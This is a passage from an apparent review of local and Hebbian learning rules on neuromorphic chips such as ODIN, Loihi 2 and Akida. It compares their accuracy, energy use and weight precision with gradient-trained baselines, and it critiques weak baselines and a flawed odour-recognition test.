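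The hardware savings are estimates from chip-design software for a 28-nanometre process, not measurements on a finished chip. One update circuit would take up 30 square micrometres and use 0.011 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per update, compared with 655 square micrometres and 0.58 picojoules for an earlier design. The estimate assumes a clock speed of 8.7 gigahertz, well above that of commercial processors.

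The update circuit also uses only a small part of the total energy. Xia and colleagues' complete learning engine, with eight neurons and 16 connections, uses 1.53 picojoules per clock cycle, and even 16 update circuits would account for only about 0.18 of that. The engine takes up about 133 square micrometres per connection, compared with 1.3 for the whole of ODIN, which was made in a process of the same generation. Xia and colleagues' design needs more neuron and update circuits as it grows, whereas ODIN uses one set of circuits for all its connections in turn.

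### How many bits a weight needs

With typical settings, two spikes 10 milliseconds apart change a weight by about 0.006. If weights run from 0 to 1, an eight-bit weight moves in steps of 0.004 and a four-bit weight in steps of 0.067. With four-bit weights, the change of 0.006 rounds to zero, so the network learns nothing from the pair.

The chip can get round this with random updates. It changes the weight by a full step of 0.067 with a probability of 9% and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average change is still 0.006. *Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* (Friedmann, Frémaux and colleagues, 2013) tested this in simulations of reward-modulated STDP. Five neurons with 250 inputs each had to learn to fire at set times, with one reward per trial as their only feedback. Six-bit weights did as well as continuous ones. Four-bit weights did worse with ordinary updates, but nearly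 as well as continuous ones with random updates.

Another method is to collect small changes until they add up to a full step. A wafer-sized system from the European FACETS project does this with a small capacitor at each connection, and a shared digital circuit then changes the four-bit weight. In *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?* (2012), Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues found in simulations that four bits were sufficient for their test network. They add that more bits might not help, given the other limits of such circuits. They tested whether the network would behave like the theoretical model, not how accurate it would be on images.

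One-bit weights are harder to train. In *On Practical Issues for Stochastic STDP Hardware With 1-bit Synaptic Weights*, Yousefzadeh, Stromatias and colleagues (2018) used the STDP rule to set the probability that a weight switches between 0 and 1. They got no reasonable learning until they added several measures, such as adaptive thresholds and a constant sum for each neuron's incoming weights. Keeping the sum constant makes each weight change depend on the neuron's other weights, which is the problem Oja's rule was meant to solve.

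One study compared features learned by STDP with random one-bit weights, using the same trained classifier on top. Learning always helped on both MNIST and event-camera recordings of playing-card symbols, but it helped less as the layer grew. A chip with enough neurons could therefore do nearly as well with random weights and no STDP circuits in that layer.

### ODIN's energy and accuracy

ODIN has 65,536 connections, each with a three-bit weight and one bit that switches learning on or off. Half of the chip's 0.086 square millimetres is memory for these connections, and the circuits that compute weight changes take up a negligible share. Each core of TrueNorth, an IBM chip with transistors of the same size, has as many neurons and connections as ODIN. The core has one-bit weights and cannot learn, yet it is slightly larger, at 0.095 square millimetres.

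Researchers usually measure a spiking chip's energy use per synaptic operation, in which one spike passes through one connection. On ODIN, each operation includes reading the weight, applying the SDSP learning rule and updating the receiving neuron. At its full speed of 37.5 million operations per second, the chip draws 477 microwatts, or 12.7 picojoules per operation. If its neurons fire 10 times a second, a rate closer to the brain's, the power falls to 35 microwatts but the energy per operation rises to 54 picojoules, because the chip leaks current even when idle. A device that processes sensor data in real time may use closer to 54 picojoules per operation.

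For the MNIST test, Frenkel and colleagues shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and connected every pixel to ten output neurons, one for each digit. During training, a teacher signal made the correct neuron fire often and kept the others quiet. Training used 6,000 images, each shown once. For comparison, they also trained the same network by gradient descent on a computer, using all 60,000 images 100 times each, and loaded the resulting weights onto the chip.

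| Source of the weights | Input code | Accuracy | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSP on the chip | Firing rate | 85% | 404 nJ |
| SDSP on the chip | Firing order | 84.5% | 15 nJ |
| Gradient descent elsewhere | Firing rate | 91.9% | 451 nJ |
| Gradient descent elsewhere | Firing order | 91.4% | 15 nJ |

With the firing-order code, each pixel fires once, the brightest first, and the first output neuron to fire gives the answer. At 12.7 picojoules per operation, 15 nanojoules is enough for about 1,200 operations and 404 nanojoules for about 32,000. The low energy per image therefore comes from using few spikes. It is the same for both sets of weights, so the learning rule saves no energy when the chip classifies images.

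The learning rule explains most of the roughly seven-point gap. Both sets of weights have three bits, so low precision isn't the reason. Accuracy with SDSP also stopped improving at 6,000 images, even with more images or repeated ones. The gradient-trained network does about as well as a linear classifier on full-size MNIST images, which is roughly the most that ten neurons without a hidden layer can achieve.

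Larger STDP networks on hardware have done better, such as the 384-neuron design from 2022 that reached 93% on MNIST. MorphIC, which has 2,048 neurons and more than two million connections, is often cited for its 97.8% on MNIST, but the weights for that result also came from gradient descent on another computer. Its on-chip learning, a random version of SDSP for one-bit weights, was tested on telling eight patterns apart, so the chip's MNIST accuracy when it learns by itself is unknown.

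### Analog circuits and memory devices

Analog chips imitate neurons with small currents and voltages instead of computing with digital numbers. Their energy figures often cover only part of the chip, which can make them look far lower than ODIN's. DYNAPs, an analog chip from 2017 that doesn't learn, uses 0.134 picojoules for each additional synaptic operation, but about 30 picojoules per operation when the power of the entire chip is included. ODIN uses 8.4 picojoules by the first measure and 12.7 by the second. Frenkel and colleagues, who compiled these numbers, warn that chip designers measure energy in different ways, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

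Extra precision also takes more chip area in analog circuits than in digital ones. Each added bit needs only one more digital memory cell per weight, but it doubles the size of the circuit that turns the stored weight into a current. Most analog chips that store weights digitally therefore use four to six bits.

Gautam and Kohno (2023), in *Adaptive STDP-based on-chip spike pattern detection*, built and tested an analog chip that learns with four-bit weights. It has one neuron with 256 connections, each with its own learning circuit and a rectangular timing window. The window for weakening a connection gets longer during learning, which makes the neuron more selective. In earlier simulations, described in *An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems*, the lengthening window let four-bit weights match higher-precision ones.

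The neuron received 225 seconds of random spikes in which a 50-millisecond pattern kept recurring, and it had to learn, without labels, to fire only during the pattern. The chip succeeded in 96% of 50 runs when the pattern filled a quarter of the recording and involved all 256 inputs, but in only 14% when the pattern filled a tenth, involved half of the inputs and included extra noise. Simulations of the ideal circuit did no better, so the failures come more from the difficulty of the task than from flaws in the chip.

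Each connection takes up 4,400 square micrometres in an old 250-nanometre process. Even if the circuit shrank in proportion to ODIN's transistors, each connection would still take up about 55 square micrometres, 80 times the area of a connection in ODIN.

Memory devices such as memristors could make analog connections much smaller. A memristor stores a weight as its electrical resistance, and voltage pulses change that resistance. According to Gautam and Kohno, such devices had not reliably stored more than three bits by 2023, and some need pulses of more than 2.5 volts to change a weight, which is high for a modern chip.

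*A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP* (2014) proposes building each weight from several memristors that switch on or off at random. In simulations, networks with only one memristor per weight still learned recognisable, though noisy, digit shapes. These results support the learning principle but don't show how much energy a working chip would use.

### Gradient learning on similar hardware

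The accuracy of ODIN's gradient descent can be compared with SDSP's, but the training energy can only be estimated because gradient descent ran on another computer. SDSP used 105 nanojoules per training image, 95 of them for the teacher signal. Training on 6,000 images used 0.63 millijoules.

Gradient descent on a network this small needs about two multiply-adds per weight, one to compute the output and one for the gradient, or 5,120 per image. At 4.6 picojoules each, the figure Zhang and colleagues used for their estimates, that is about 24 nanojoules. This leaves out data movement, which can use more energy than the arithmetic, but it suggests that SDSP has no large energy advantage per image. SDSP's advantage comes from training on 1,000 times fewer images. With six million image presentations, the arithmetic for gradient descent would take about 0.14 joules, more than 200 times SDSP's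 total.

Gradient learning needs more on-chip memory. When developers train a network with one-bit weights by backpropagation, they usually keep a 32-bit copy of every weight to accumulate small changes. For MorphIC's two million connections, these copies would add more than 64 million bits to the roughly two million the weights occupy. The random SDSP rule changes the one-bit weights directly, so it needs no copy.

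Some chips learn by gradient methods. A 2015 chip by Kim and colleagues uses stochastic gradient descent and stores weights with up to 14 bits. It holds about 66,000 connections per square millimetre in a 65-nanometre process. At ODIN's transistor size, it would hold roughly 360,000 per square millimetre, about half of ODIN's density.

e-prop suits sequences better than either of these methods, but its general form needs a trace for every connection, whereas SDSP adds only a three-bit calcium value to each neuron. Frenkel and Indiveri's ReckOn chip, presented in 2022, shows that the extra circuits can still be small. It has an area of less than a square millimetre and learns from inputs that last for seconds.

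## On which tasks do local rules match gradient-trained models?

Local rules match or come close to gradient-trained models when the inputs are simple, when a pretrained network supplies features that already separate the classes, when labels are scarce but unlabelled data are plentiful, or when data arrive as a stream and the model must learn from each example before it sees the next. On simple inputs such as MNIST digits, SoftHebb is 0.1 points behind backpropagation. Several of the published results in these four situations use weak or unequal baselines.

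### Simple inputs with added noise

Almost any method does well on clean MNIST digits, so Zhang (2026, *RECAP*) tested a Hebbian readout on corrupted ones. RECAP starts with a reservoir, an untrained random recurrent network of 1,024 neurons. The program feeds it each image for 60 time steps, averages each neuron's activity and rounds the average to one of eight levels. It then records which pairs of neurons share a level.

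Each class has a table with one entry per pair of neurons. If a training image of that class puts both neurons on the same level, the entry rises by 0.6, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it shrinks by 4%, so an entry of 1 falls to a half after 17 mismatches in a row. After training, the program keeps the largest 30% of entries in each table. It assigns a new image to the class whose table overlaps most with the image's pairs.

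All the models in the comparison trained only on clean digits. The test images covered 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths.

| Model | Error on clean digits | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 11.7% | 34.1% |
| Same reservoir with an ordinary linear readout | 6.3% | 55.0% |
| Fully connected network, backpropagation | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| ResNet-18, backpropagation | 0.9% | 99.9% |

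The last column shows how far a model's error rises above its error on clean digits, as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Because the measure subtracts the clean error, a model with a higher clean error can still score better. If a corruption raised AlexNet's error by 20 points, RECAP's error would rise by about 7 points to 19%, and the fully connected network's by about 10 points to 12%. If all corruptions were equally hard, RECAP would make fewer mistakes than the fully connected network only where AlexNet's error rose by more than about 54 points, and fewer than ResNet-18 where it rose by more than about 16 points.

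The comparison is fair in that no model saw corrupted images during training, but it omits the usual remedy for gradient-trained networks, training on distorted images. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the Hebbian rule, because RECAP differs from the linear readout in its rounding, its use of pairs and its size as well as in how it learns. RECAP's ten tables have about 10 million entries, while the linear readout has about 10,000 weights. Zhang presents RECAP as a method for robustness, not as a replacement for deep classifiers on clean images.

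### Prototypes on fixed features

A local rule has an easier task when a pretrained network already extracts useful features from each image, because the rule only has to train the final layer. When that layer learns from a stream of images, gradient descent is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. For example, training only on keyboards for a while overwrites what the network learned earlier about cups.

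Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Intel, built a final layer that learns from such a stream on Intel's neuromorphic chip, in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*. Each video frame first goes through EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network trained on ImageNet with backpropagation and then kept fixed. It outputs 1,280 numbers, which the program scales to a vector of length one. The final layer stores vectors of the same kind, called prototypes, each with a class label. It predicts the label of the prototype most similar to the input.

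The chip finds that prototype through spike timing. Each prototype neuron's value starts at its similarity to the input and rises by a fixed amount per time step until it reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. With a threshold of 1.2 and a rise of 0.1 per step, a neuron with a similarity of 0.9 fires at step 3 and one with 0.7 at step 5. The first spike silences the other neurons. Similarities of 0.95 and 0.91 would both produce a spike at step 3, so the chip can't distinguish such close matches, which lowers accuracy a little.

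If no prototype neuron fires in time, another neuron signals that the input is novel. An unused neuron then copies the input into its weights and becomes a new prototype. If a prototype does win, the full algorithm changes only the winner's weights:

Δw = α · (r · x − |r| · y · w)

Here x is the input, w the prototype, y their similarity and α the neuron's own learning rate. The third factor r is +1 if the prediction was right, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 for every neuron that didn't win. With r = 1, the rule is the winner-take-all form of Oja's rule. The learning rate is one divided by a score that goes up with each correct prediction and down with each wrong one, so reliable prototypes change slowly, which protects old classes from being overwritten.

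Suppose a prototype is (1, 0), the input is (0.8, 0.6) and α is 0.1, so the similarity is 0.8. After a correct prediction, the prototype becomes (1, 0.06), which points slightly more towards the input. After a wrong one, it becomes (0.84, −0.06), which points further from the input and is about 16% shorter. The prototype then responds more weakly until correct predictions restore its length. Reversing the whole update after a mistake would avoid the shortening, but a prototype that was already slightly too long would grow with every mistake. Hajizada and colleagues therefore reverse only the first term.

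The version that ran on the chip uses very little of this rule. Each prototype copies one input and never changes again, and a misclassified input creates a new prototype. The chip's accuracy therefore comes from storing well-chosen examples rather than gradual Oja-type learning. The chip version needs about twice as many prototypes as the fully adaptive version, which has so far run only in simulation.

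### The OpenLORIS test

OpenLORIS is a video dataset for testing object recognition in robots, with 121 objects in 40 categories. In the 1-shot test, the system received one short clip per category, one category after another. The 25-shot test had 25 rounds with one clip per category in each, about 60,000 frames in total. The system received each frame once, in the original order.

The other methods ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board for robots and cameras. The table gives the time and energy for predicting one frame's label and then learning from it, on whichever of the board's processors was faster for each method. All the methods used the same features.

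| Method | 1-shot accuracy | 25-shot accuracy | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes on Loihi 2, 8-bit | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Adaptive prototypes, floating point, CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Nearest class mean, CPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 0.73 ms | 4.84 mJ |
| Replay, GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

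Replay is the strongest gradient-trained competitor. It stores some earlier examples and mixes them with each new one to prevent forgetting. In the 1-shot test, gradient descent without replay lost an average of 65 points per class from peak accuracy by the end, against 13 points with the chip's prototypes. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) doesn't use gradient descent. It keeps an average for each class and a shared matrix of how the features vary together, which has about 1.6 million entries for 1,280 features.

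In the 1-shot test, the methods differ by less than four points, and results vary by about 2.5 points with the order of the classes, so no method clearly wins. With 25 shots, the chip comes within a point of replay but makes 2.6 times as many mistakes as SLDA. It is also three points behind the adaptive prototypes in floating point. Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of that loss to a lower similarity threshold, which they chose to reduce the number of prototypes and the time and energy the chip needs.

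This comparison with gradient descent is a fair test of the final layer, since every method got the same features and frames. But most of the accuracy comes from the features, which were learned with backpropagation. Nearest class mean, which only keeps a running average for each class, reaches 84.5% on them. The comparison also lacks a final layer trained on all the frames in shuffled order, which would show how much accuracy is lost by training on the stream.

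Learning from a stream is much harder without pretrained features. Orani (2026), in *Implementation of a Hippocampal-Cortical spiking neural network for memory semantization*, adapted a network that learns directly from digit images using a three-factor form of STDP, in alternating phases modelled on waking and sleep. The network reached about 82% accuracy on ordinary MNIST, 90% when the digits came in five successive groups, and 78% when successive tasks rotated the images. All three scores are within four points of the original simulation, but 82% is well below what a linear classifier gets on raw pixels. Loihi 2 ran the network only after training was finished.

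### What the Loihi 2 energy figures compare

The first version of the Loihi 2 study, from November 2025, reported that the chip was 70 times faster than SLDA on the Jetson's GPU and used 5,600 times less energy. The October 2026 version reduces these figures to 6.5 and 403. The chip's time and energy are the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from a more efficient implementation of SLDA. The new figures still compare different algorithms on different hardware, and the chip's algorithm is 6.2 points less accurate.

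The fairest comparison for the chip is with the adaptive prototype algorithm running on the Jetson's CPU. Hajizada and colleagues first measured that algorithm at 1.19 milliseconds and 9.38 millijoules, and later at 0.54 milliseconds and 3.52 millijoules. Against the later figures, the chip is 1.6 times faster and uses 70 times less energy. During a learning step, the chip draws about 0.15 watts and the Jetson about 6.5.

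Most of the Jetson's power goes to keeping the board running. Counting only dynamic energy, the extra energy a task uses above idle, the CPU needs 0.41 millijoules per step and the chip about 0.01. By that measure the chip uses roughly 40 times less energy, though its figure is too heavily rounded for a precise ratio.

All these figures exclude the feature extractor. On the Jetson's GPU, an 8-bit version of EfficientNet-B0 takes 2.4 milliseconds and 6.7 millijoules of dynamic energy per frame. If the prototypes ran on the CPU, the whole system would use about 7.1 millijoules per frame. Moving them to Loihi 2 would cut this by about 6%, to 6.7 millijoules, before counting the energy to send the features between chips. Total time would fall by about 7%. The energy reduction is larger when compared with running SLDA on the GPU, because SLDA accounts for about half of the dynamic energy when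 the extractor uses 8-bit numbers.

The chip saves energy because each weight sits next to the circuit that uses it and because the chip draws little power. It still performs the equivalent of about 560,000 multiply-adds per step, more than six times as many as the prototype algorithm on the Jetson. On the Jetson's GPU, replay does almost 100 times as much arithmetic as nearest class mean but takes only 1.5 times as long, because launching the job takes most of the time, as it did in Spyra and Dzwinel's small networks.

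Hajizada and colleagues also measured which kinds of sparsity saved time on the Loihi 2 chip. The chip processes each frame over 20 time steps and could in principle update weights at every one. Updating them once per frame made the learning phase almost 20 times shorter and the whole step 5.6 times faster. Input vectors with half their values at zero shortened the spiking phase by about 28%. Winner-take-all learning, in which one neuron learns instead of hundreds, saved no time, because the chip's learning circuit reads every weight that can learn before it works out that most of them won't change. Hajizada and colleagues suggest that future chips should check for a winner before reading the weights.

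The design also has to change before it can store many more prototypes. Each prototype neuron silences every other one through a direct connection, so 300 neurons need about 90,000 such connections and 3,000 would need about nine million. A shared relay neuron could cut this to a few thousand.

### Few labels

Two-factor rules don't need labels, so they can learn from all the available images even if people have labelled only a few. SoftHebb did this when it outperformed backpropagation on STL-10. Lagani and colleagues tested the approach systematically by training every layer except the last with a Hebbian rule on all the images, then training the whole network by backpropagation on a labelled share of between 1% and 100%. Their Hebbian stage therefore prepares the network for backpropagation rather than replacing it.

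On CIFAR-10, they compared it with pretraining by a variational autoencoder. On ImageNet, they trained VGG-11 with and without Hebbian pretraining. They couldn't use an autoencoder on ImageNet because its decoder, which mirrors the encoder, made the network too deep to train. The CIFAR-10 scores below are top-1 and the ImageNet scores are top-5.

| Share of labels | CIFAR-10, autoencoder | CIFAR-10, soft winner-take-all | CIFAR-10, Hebbian principal components | ImageNet, no pretraining | ImageNet, soft winner-take-all | ImageNet, Hebbian principal components |
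|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.5% | 30.2% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| 2% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |
| 5% | 32.8% | 48.4% | 52.2% | 49.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 58.0% | 57.4% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 65.5% |
| 25% | 68.7% | 69.9% | 64.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| 100% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |

With labels for 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1%, Hebbian principal component analysis is 17 points more accurate than the autoencoder. With 25% of the labels, soft winner-take-all learning is only one point ahead of the autoencoder, and Hebbian principal component analysis is behind it. On ImageNet, Hebbian pretraining raises accuracy by up to five points when 1% or 2% of the images have labels. The gain disappears by 10%, and when all the images have labels, pretraining lowers accuracy by one and a half to two points.

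The autoencoder is a weak baseline. On a smaller ten-layer network, it overtook both Hebbian rules on ImageNet once 4% of the images were labelled. With 10% labelled, it reached 43.7% accuracy, while VGG-11 without pretraining reached 65.6%, so the choice of network mattered much more than pretraining. Lagani and colleagues didn't test self-supervised methods that compare altered copies of the same image, or methods in which the network labels images for itself. They argue that such methods could work alongside Hebbian pretraining. They chose their settings by accuracy on labelled validation images, which someone with only 500 labels may not have.

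The benefit also depends on how the features will be used. Lagani and colleagues built an image search that looks for pictures of the same class as a query. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, Hebbian principal component analysis scored 37.4 on a 100-point measure of search quality, against 21.9 for the autoencoder. With VGG-11 and 1% of the labels, soft winner-take-all pretraining raised classification accuracy by almost five points but lowered search quality from 4.8 to 3.6.

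*Biologically-inspired Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation for Biomedical Imaging* (2024) applies the same two-stage method to medical image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. This required a new form of the Hebbian update for the layers that enlarge an image back to full size.

Hebbian learning may also need fewer unlabelled examples. *Unsupervised Hebbian Learning on Point Sets in StarCraft II* (2022) describes a network that reconstructs and predicts sets of points from the video game. When the encoder was trained by gradient descent on less than 10% of the training data, the network reconstructed the points about as badly as it did with an untrained encoder. With a Hebbian encoder, it performed well until the share fell to 1%. In both cases the rest of the network learned by gradient descent from the full data, so the result applies only to the encoder.

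### Robots that keep changing their weights

A robot's sensor readings are also a stream, and a worn motor or damaged leg can change how its body responds. Most robot controllers keep their weights fixed after training. A plastic controller changes them continually while the robot moves, usually by the rule

Δw = η · (a · x · y + b · x + c · y + d)

where x and y are the activities at the two ends of the connection. Each connection has its own a, b, c, d and learning rate η. An evolutionary search finds these numbers by trying many random variations and favouring the ones that make the robot move best. The weights themselves start out small and random, and the rule builds them up during each run.

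Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, evolved such a controller in simulation and put it on a real six-legged robot with 18 joints. The robot walked at up to 7 centimetres per second. It barely moved in 20 seconds under two evolved controllers with fixed weights, one of which had a recurrent memory, although all three controllers had performed similarly in simulation.

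This comparison doesn't include a gradient-trained controller. Leung and colleagues explain that they designed the reward for evolution, so a fair test of gradient-based training would need its own reward. They also didn't vary friction, mass or terrain during training, which is the usual way to prepare a fixed controller for a real robot. The fixed controllers might have walked if they had been trained with that variation.

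*Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) includes a baseline trained by gradient descent, though only in simulation. The baseline uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives average scores on four simulated bodies (higher is better). The Hebbian controller shown averages activity over ten time steps and updates its weights every fourth step.

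| Controller | Swimmer | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, 16 hidden neurons | 364 | 4,100 | 7,394 | 4,047 |
| Evolved fixed weights, similar number of parameters | 362 | 4,186 | 3,169 | 4,311 |
| PPO, 16 hidden neurons | 134 | 2,641 | 3,723 | 4,023 |
| PPO, two hidden layers of 64 | 136 | 4,069 | 9,645 | 7,948 |

The Hebbian controller beat the small PPO network on three of the four bodies and tied with it on Walker2D. The larger PPO network scored about the same as the Hebbian controller on Hopper and much higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. In both comparisons, the controllers differed in size and training. For HalfCheetah, the Hebbian controller has 1,840 evolved parameters, five per connection, while the small PPO network has 390 and the large one 5,702. PPO trained for 80 million time steps with default settings. Evolution tested 128 controllers four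 times each in each of 1,000 generations, or about 500 million steps if each test lasts the usual 1,000. Dittrich and colleagues describe the PPO scores as reference points, not direct benchmarks.

In some of these controllers, plasticity helps move the robot's legs rather than working as learning in the usual sense. When the rule updated the weights at every time step, they oscillated in rhythm with the robot's gait. When Dittrich and colleagues paused these updates partway through a run, the simulated cheetah could no longer move. With slower, averaged updates, the weights soon settled, and pausing the updates hardly mattered. A collision with a hanging 50-kilogram mass briefly disturbed the weights, but they returned to nearly the same values.

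Dittrich and colleagues also tested adaptation to damage by shortening one leg of a simulated four-legged robot. They trained Hebbian and PPO controllers on an intact robot and on robots with a damaged front leg. The PPO controllers scored clearly higher in these conditions, but the Hebbian controllers scored higher when a rear leg was damaged, a condition not included in training. The Hebbian controllers had trained for six billion time steps and the PPO controllers for one billion. A gradient-trained controller with a recurrent memory would have been a stronger baseline, since memory lets a network adjust its behaviour without changing its weights.

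Plasticity can also be added to an otherwise frozen controller. *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (2026) tests a broader kind of fast weight change in a system built around a fixed model of how the robot's body responds. With the motors 40% weaker, a simulated walker's score fell from 985 to 705, and two versions of the method raised it to 861 and 840, recovering about half of the loss. Scores for other simulated bodies recovered less. With the motors 30% weaker, a cheetah's score fell from 856 to 350 and recovered to 446 at best. A one-legged hopper's score fell from 567 to 7 and recovered only to 16.

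## Which devices learn with these rules today?

The clearest example on sale is Akida, a neuromorphic chip from BrainChip. Its first generation can train the last layer of a network with a local rule. Intel's Loihi chips can run a wider range of local rules, but Intel offers them to research partners, not as consumer products. Most demonstrations on either chip use a feature extractor trained beforehand with backpropagation on another computer.

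### Akida's keyword example

BrainChip's *Akida edge learning for keyword spotting* is a tutorial that simulates a phone owner adding new voice commands. Its feature extractor is a small convolutional network that BrainChip trained by backpropagation on recordings of 32 words, plus silence as a 33rd class. For each clip, the network outputs 64 one-bit values, of which about 22 are 1 on average.

The original last layer has one neuron per class and learned by gradient descent along with the rest of the network. With this layer, the network gets 91.7% of held-out clips right. The tutorial program replaces it with 495 neurons, 15 per class, that have one-bit weights. Each neuron has 26 of its 64 possible connections switched on. If a clip turns on 22 features and a neuron is connected to 18 of them, that neuron's sum is 18. A neuron tuned to a different word might reach only 9.

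BrainChip's *Akida user guide* describes the learning rule through its settings and gives no formula. Only neurons assigned to the clip's labelled class can learn. Each neuron has a fixed number of active connections, so it must lose one to gain another. Its plasticity value, which works like a learning rate, falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.1 as it learns. A competition setting makes neurons less likely to learn features that others have already learned. These settings fit a Hebbian rule with competition, in which the label is a third factor that switches learning on or off. BrainChip compares the 15 neurons to cluster centres, each covering a different way of saying the word.

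After one pass through about 85,000 training clips, the new layer scores 88.8%, which is 2.9 points less than the original gradient-trained layer, or about 276 more mistakes on roughly 9,400 test clips. The two layers aren't quite matched because the new one stores 31,680 one-bit weights, while the original stores 2,112 four-bit weights, which take up about a quarter of the memory. The original also had an advantage because backpropagation had shaped the features to suit it. BrainChip doesn't report results for a gradient-trained layer with one-bit weights, which would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rule and how much from the low precision.

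The program then trains the network on the words "backward", "follow" and "forward", using four recordings of each, all by one speaker. It makes 40 altered copies of each recording by shifting it in time and adding background noise, which gives 160 examples per word. Forty-five new neurons learn from these, and the old neurons don't change. The network gets all 19 test clips of the new words right. Accuracy on the original classes falls from 88.8% to 88.4%, or about 38 more errors, presumably because a new neuron sometimes matches an old word better than the old neurons do.

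The new-word test has only 19 clips, so a network that got one clip in seven wrong on average would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The test clips come from the same speaker as the training clips, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on other voices, though that may be acceptable for a device with one owner. BrainChip gives no score for a gradient-trained layer that learned the same three words.

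The tutorial also runs entirely in software on an ordinary processor. Learning the three words took 0.19 seconds there, but that time doesn't measure the chip's speed or energy use.

### Which Akida chips can learn?

BrainChip says this form of learning works only on Akida 1.0 models and devices. The rule needs a fully connected last layer with one-bit weights and one-bit inputs. According to Neural Loop's *Akida*, a reference page on the chip, that layer type exists only in Akida 1.0. BrainChip's product page is consistent with this, as it lists a processor for fully connected layers under Akida 1 but not Akida 2.

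The company's advertising is less clear. In its *Akida 2nd Generation Architecture Brief* (2023), BrainChip promised continuous on-chip learning through a new final layer, and its product page still advertises on-chip learning for the whole range. The documentation is the safer guide because it describes what developers can run.

BrainChip's newer AKD1500 chip seems to keep on-chip learning. At its launch in November 2025, the company named this as an advantage over accelerators that rely on training in the cloud. This suggests that the AKD1500 uses the first-generation design despite its later date. ShareCafe's *BrainChip Launches AKD2500 Silicon Project to Advance Akida™ 2.0 Platform* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date for prototypes of a separate chip built on the second-generation design. Neural Loop considers it unclear whether the AKD2000, a second-generation device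 planned earlier, would support on-chip learning.

Customers can buy these chips now. In June, BrainChip (2026) announced that it was shipping production quantities of the AKD1500, which draws under 300 milliwatts, for defence and wearable devices. CNX Software's *Brainchip AKD1500 PCIe/SPI Edge AI co-processor to power battery-operated wearables* (2025) lists Parsons, Bascom Hunter and Onsor Technologies as early customers. By July, BrainChip (2026) was also selling the chip on a 22-by-30-millimetre module that fits a standard slot in tablets and other portable computers.

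Sales are still small. BrainChip had revenue of US$1.89 million in 2025, up from about US$400,000 the year before, and a net loss of US$20.47 million, according to Small Caps' *Brainchip Licenses Akida 2 IP to EDGEAI, Targeting Future Royalties*.

The June announcement does not document any device that learns in the field. BrainChip mentions local learning as a capability, but describes the chip's main job as continuous inference, which means running an already trained model. It names no customer whose devices change their weights after delivery. The shipments are therefore evidence of demand for a low-power processor, but not for its learning rule.

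### Learning odours on Loihi

Loihi 2 is the newest chip on Intel's page *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, where the company says it aims to move from research prototypes to products over the coming years. Universities, companies and government laboratories can join Intel's research community for free and use its neuromorphic systems through the cloud. The applications on these pages are research projects and demonstrations, and none is a product that learns after sale.

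One of the best-known demonstrations is a network that learns to recognise gases without the pretrained feature extractor that most others need. Imam and Cleland (2019), in *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, modelled it on the part of the mammalian brain that first processes smells. The input comes from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel. Each sensor drives one main neuron, which fires earlier in a short cycle when the reading is stronger. The chip processes each set of readings, called a "sniff", for five cycles of 0.4 milliseconds each.

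Other neurons, called granule cells, learn combinations of these spikes by a form of STDP. When a granule cell fires, its connections from main neurons that fired just before get stronger and all its other connections get weaker, so it eventually responds only when a particular group of main neurons fires together. Each granule cell also inhibits one main neuron. During learning, the chip adjusts how long this inhibition lasts until it ends when the main neuron would have fired for the gas being learned.

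These pauses let the network repair a damaged pattern. If other gases corrupt some of the sensor readings, the intact ones still activate a few granule cells, which move the spikes of the corrupted neurons towards the times they had learned. The improved pattern activates more granule cells in the next cycle, and the process repeats. After the network learns a gas, the granule cells that store it stop changing, so learning another gas doesn't erase it. The program adds five new granule cells per sensor for each new gas, so the network grows to 3,600 granule cells for ten gases.

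Imam and Cleland trained the Loihi network on one sniff of each of ten gases, then tested it on the same sniffs with 60% of the readings replaced by random values. It identified all ten gases. They also trained a seven-layer autoencoder by gradient descent to restore corrupted readings. The autoencoder needed 3,000 corrupted samples per gas to match the Loihi network's accuracy, and did better with more training. When both networks learned toluene and then acetone, the Loihi network recognised both gases, but the autoencoder, which trained on acetone without replay of toluene samples, could no longer recognise toluene.

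Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, reran the published code and found problems with both the data and the test. The sensors drift over time, and the gas recordings come from separate batches made over nine months, so a program can tell the gases apart by the date of the recording. The network "recognised" toluene just as well from readings taken five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel.

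The test also reused the training data. With 60% of the readings replaced, about 29 of the 72 values in each test sniff were still exact copies of the training sniff. When Dennler and colleagues trained the network on one recording of a gas and tested it on another, it failed to recognise the gas. After they corrected for drift, it failed even without added noise. On the original test, a short program that counted exact matches between the test sniff and each stored sniff was at least as accurate as the network.

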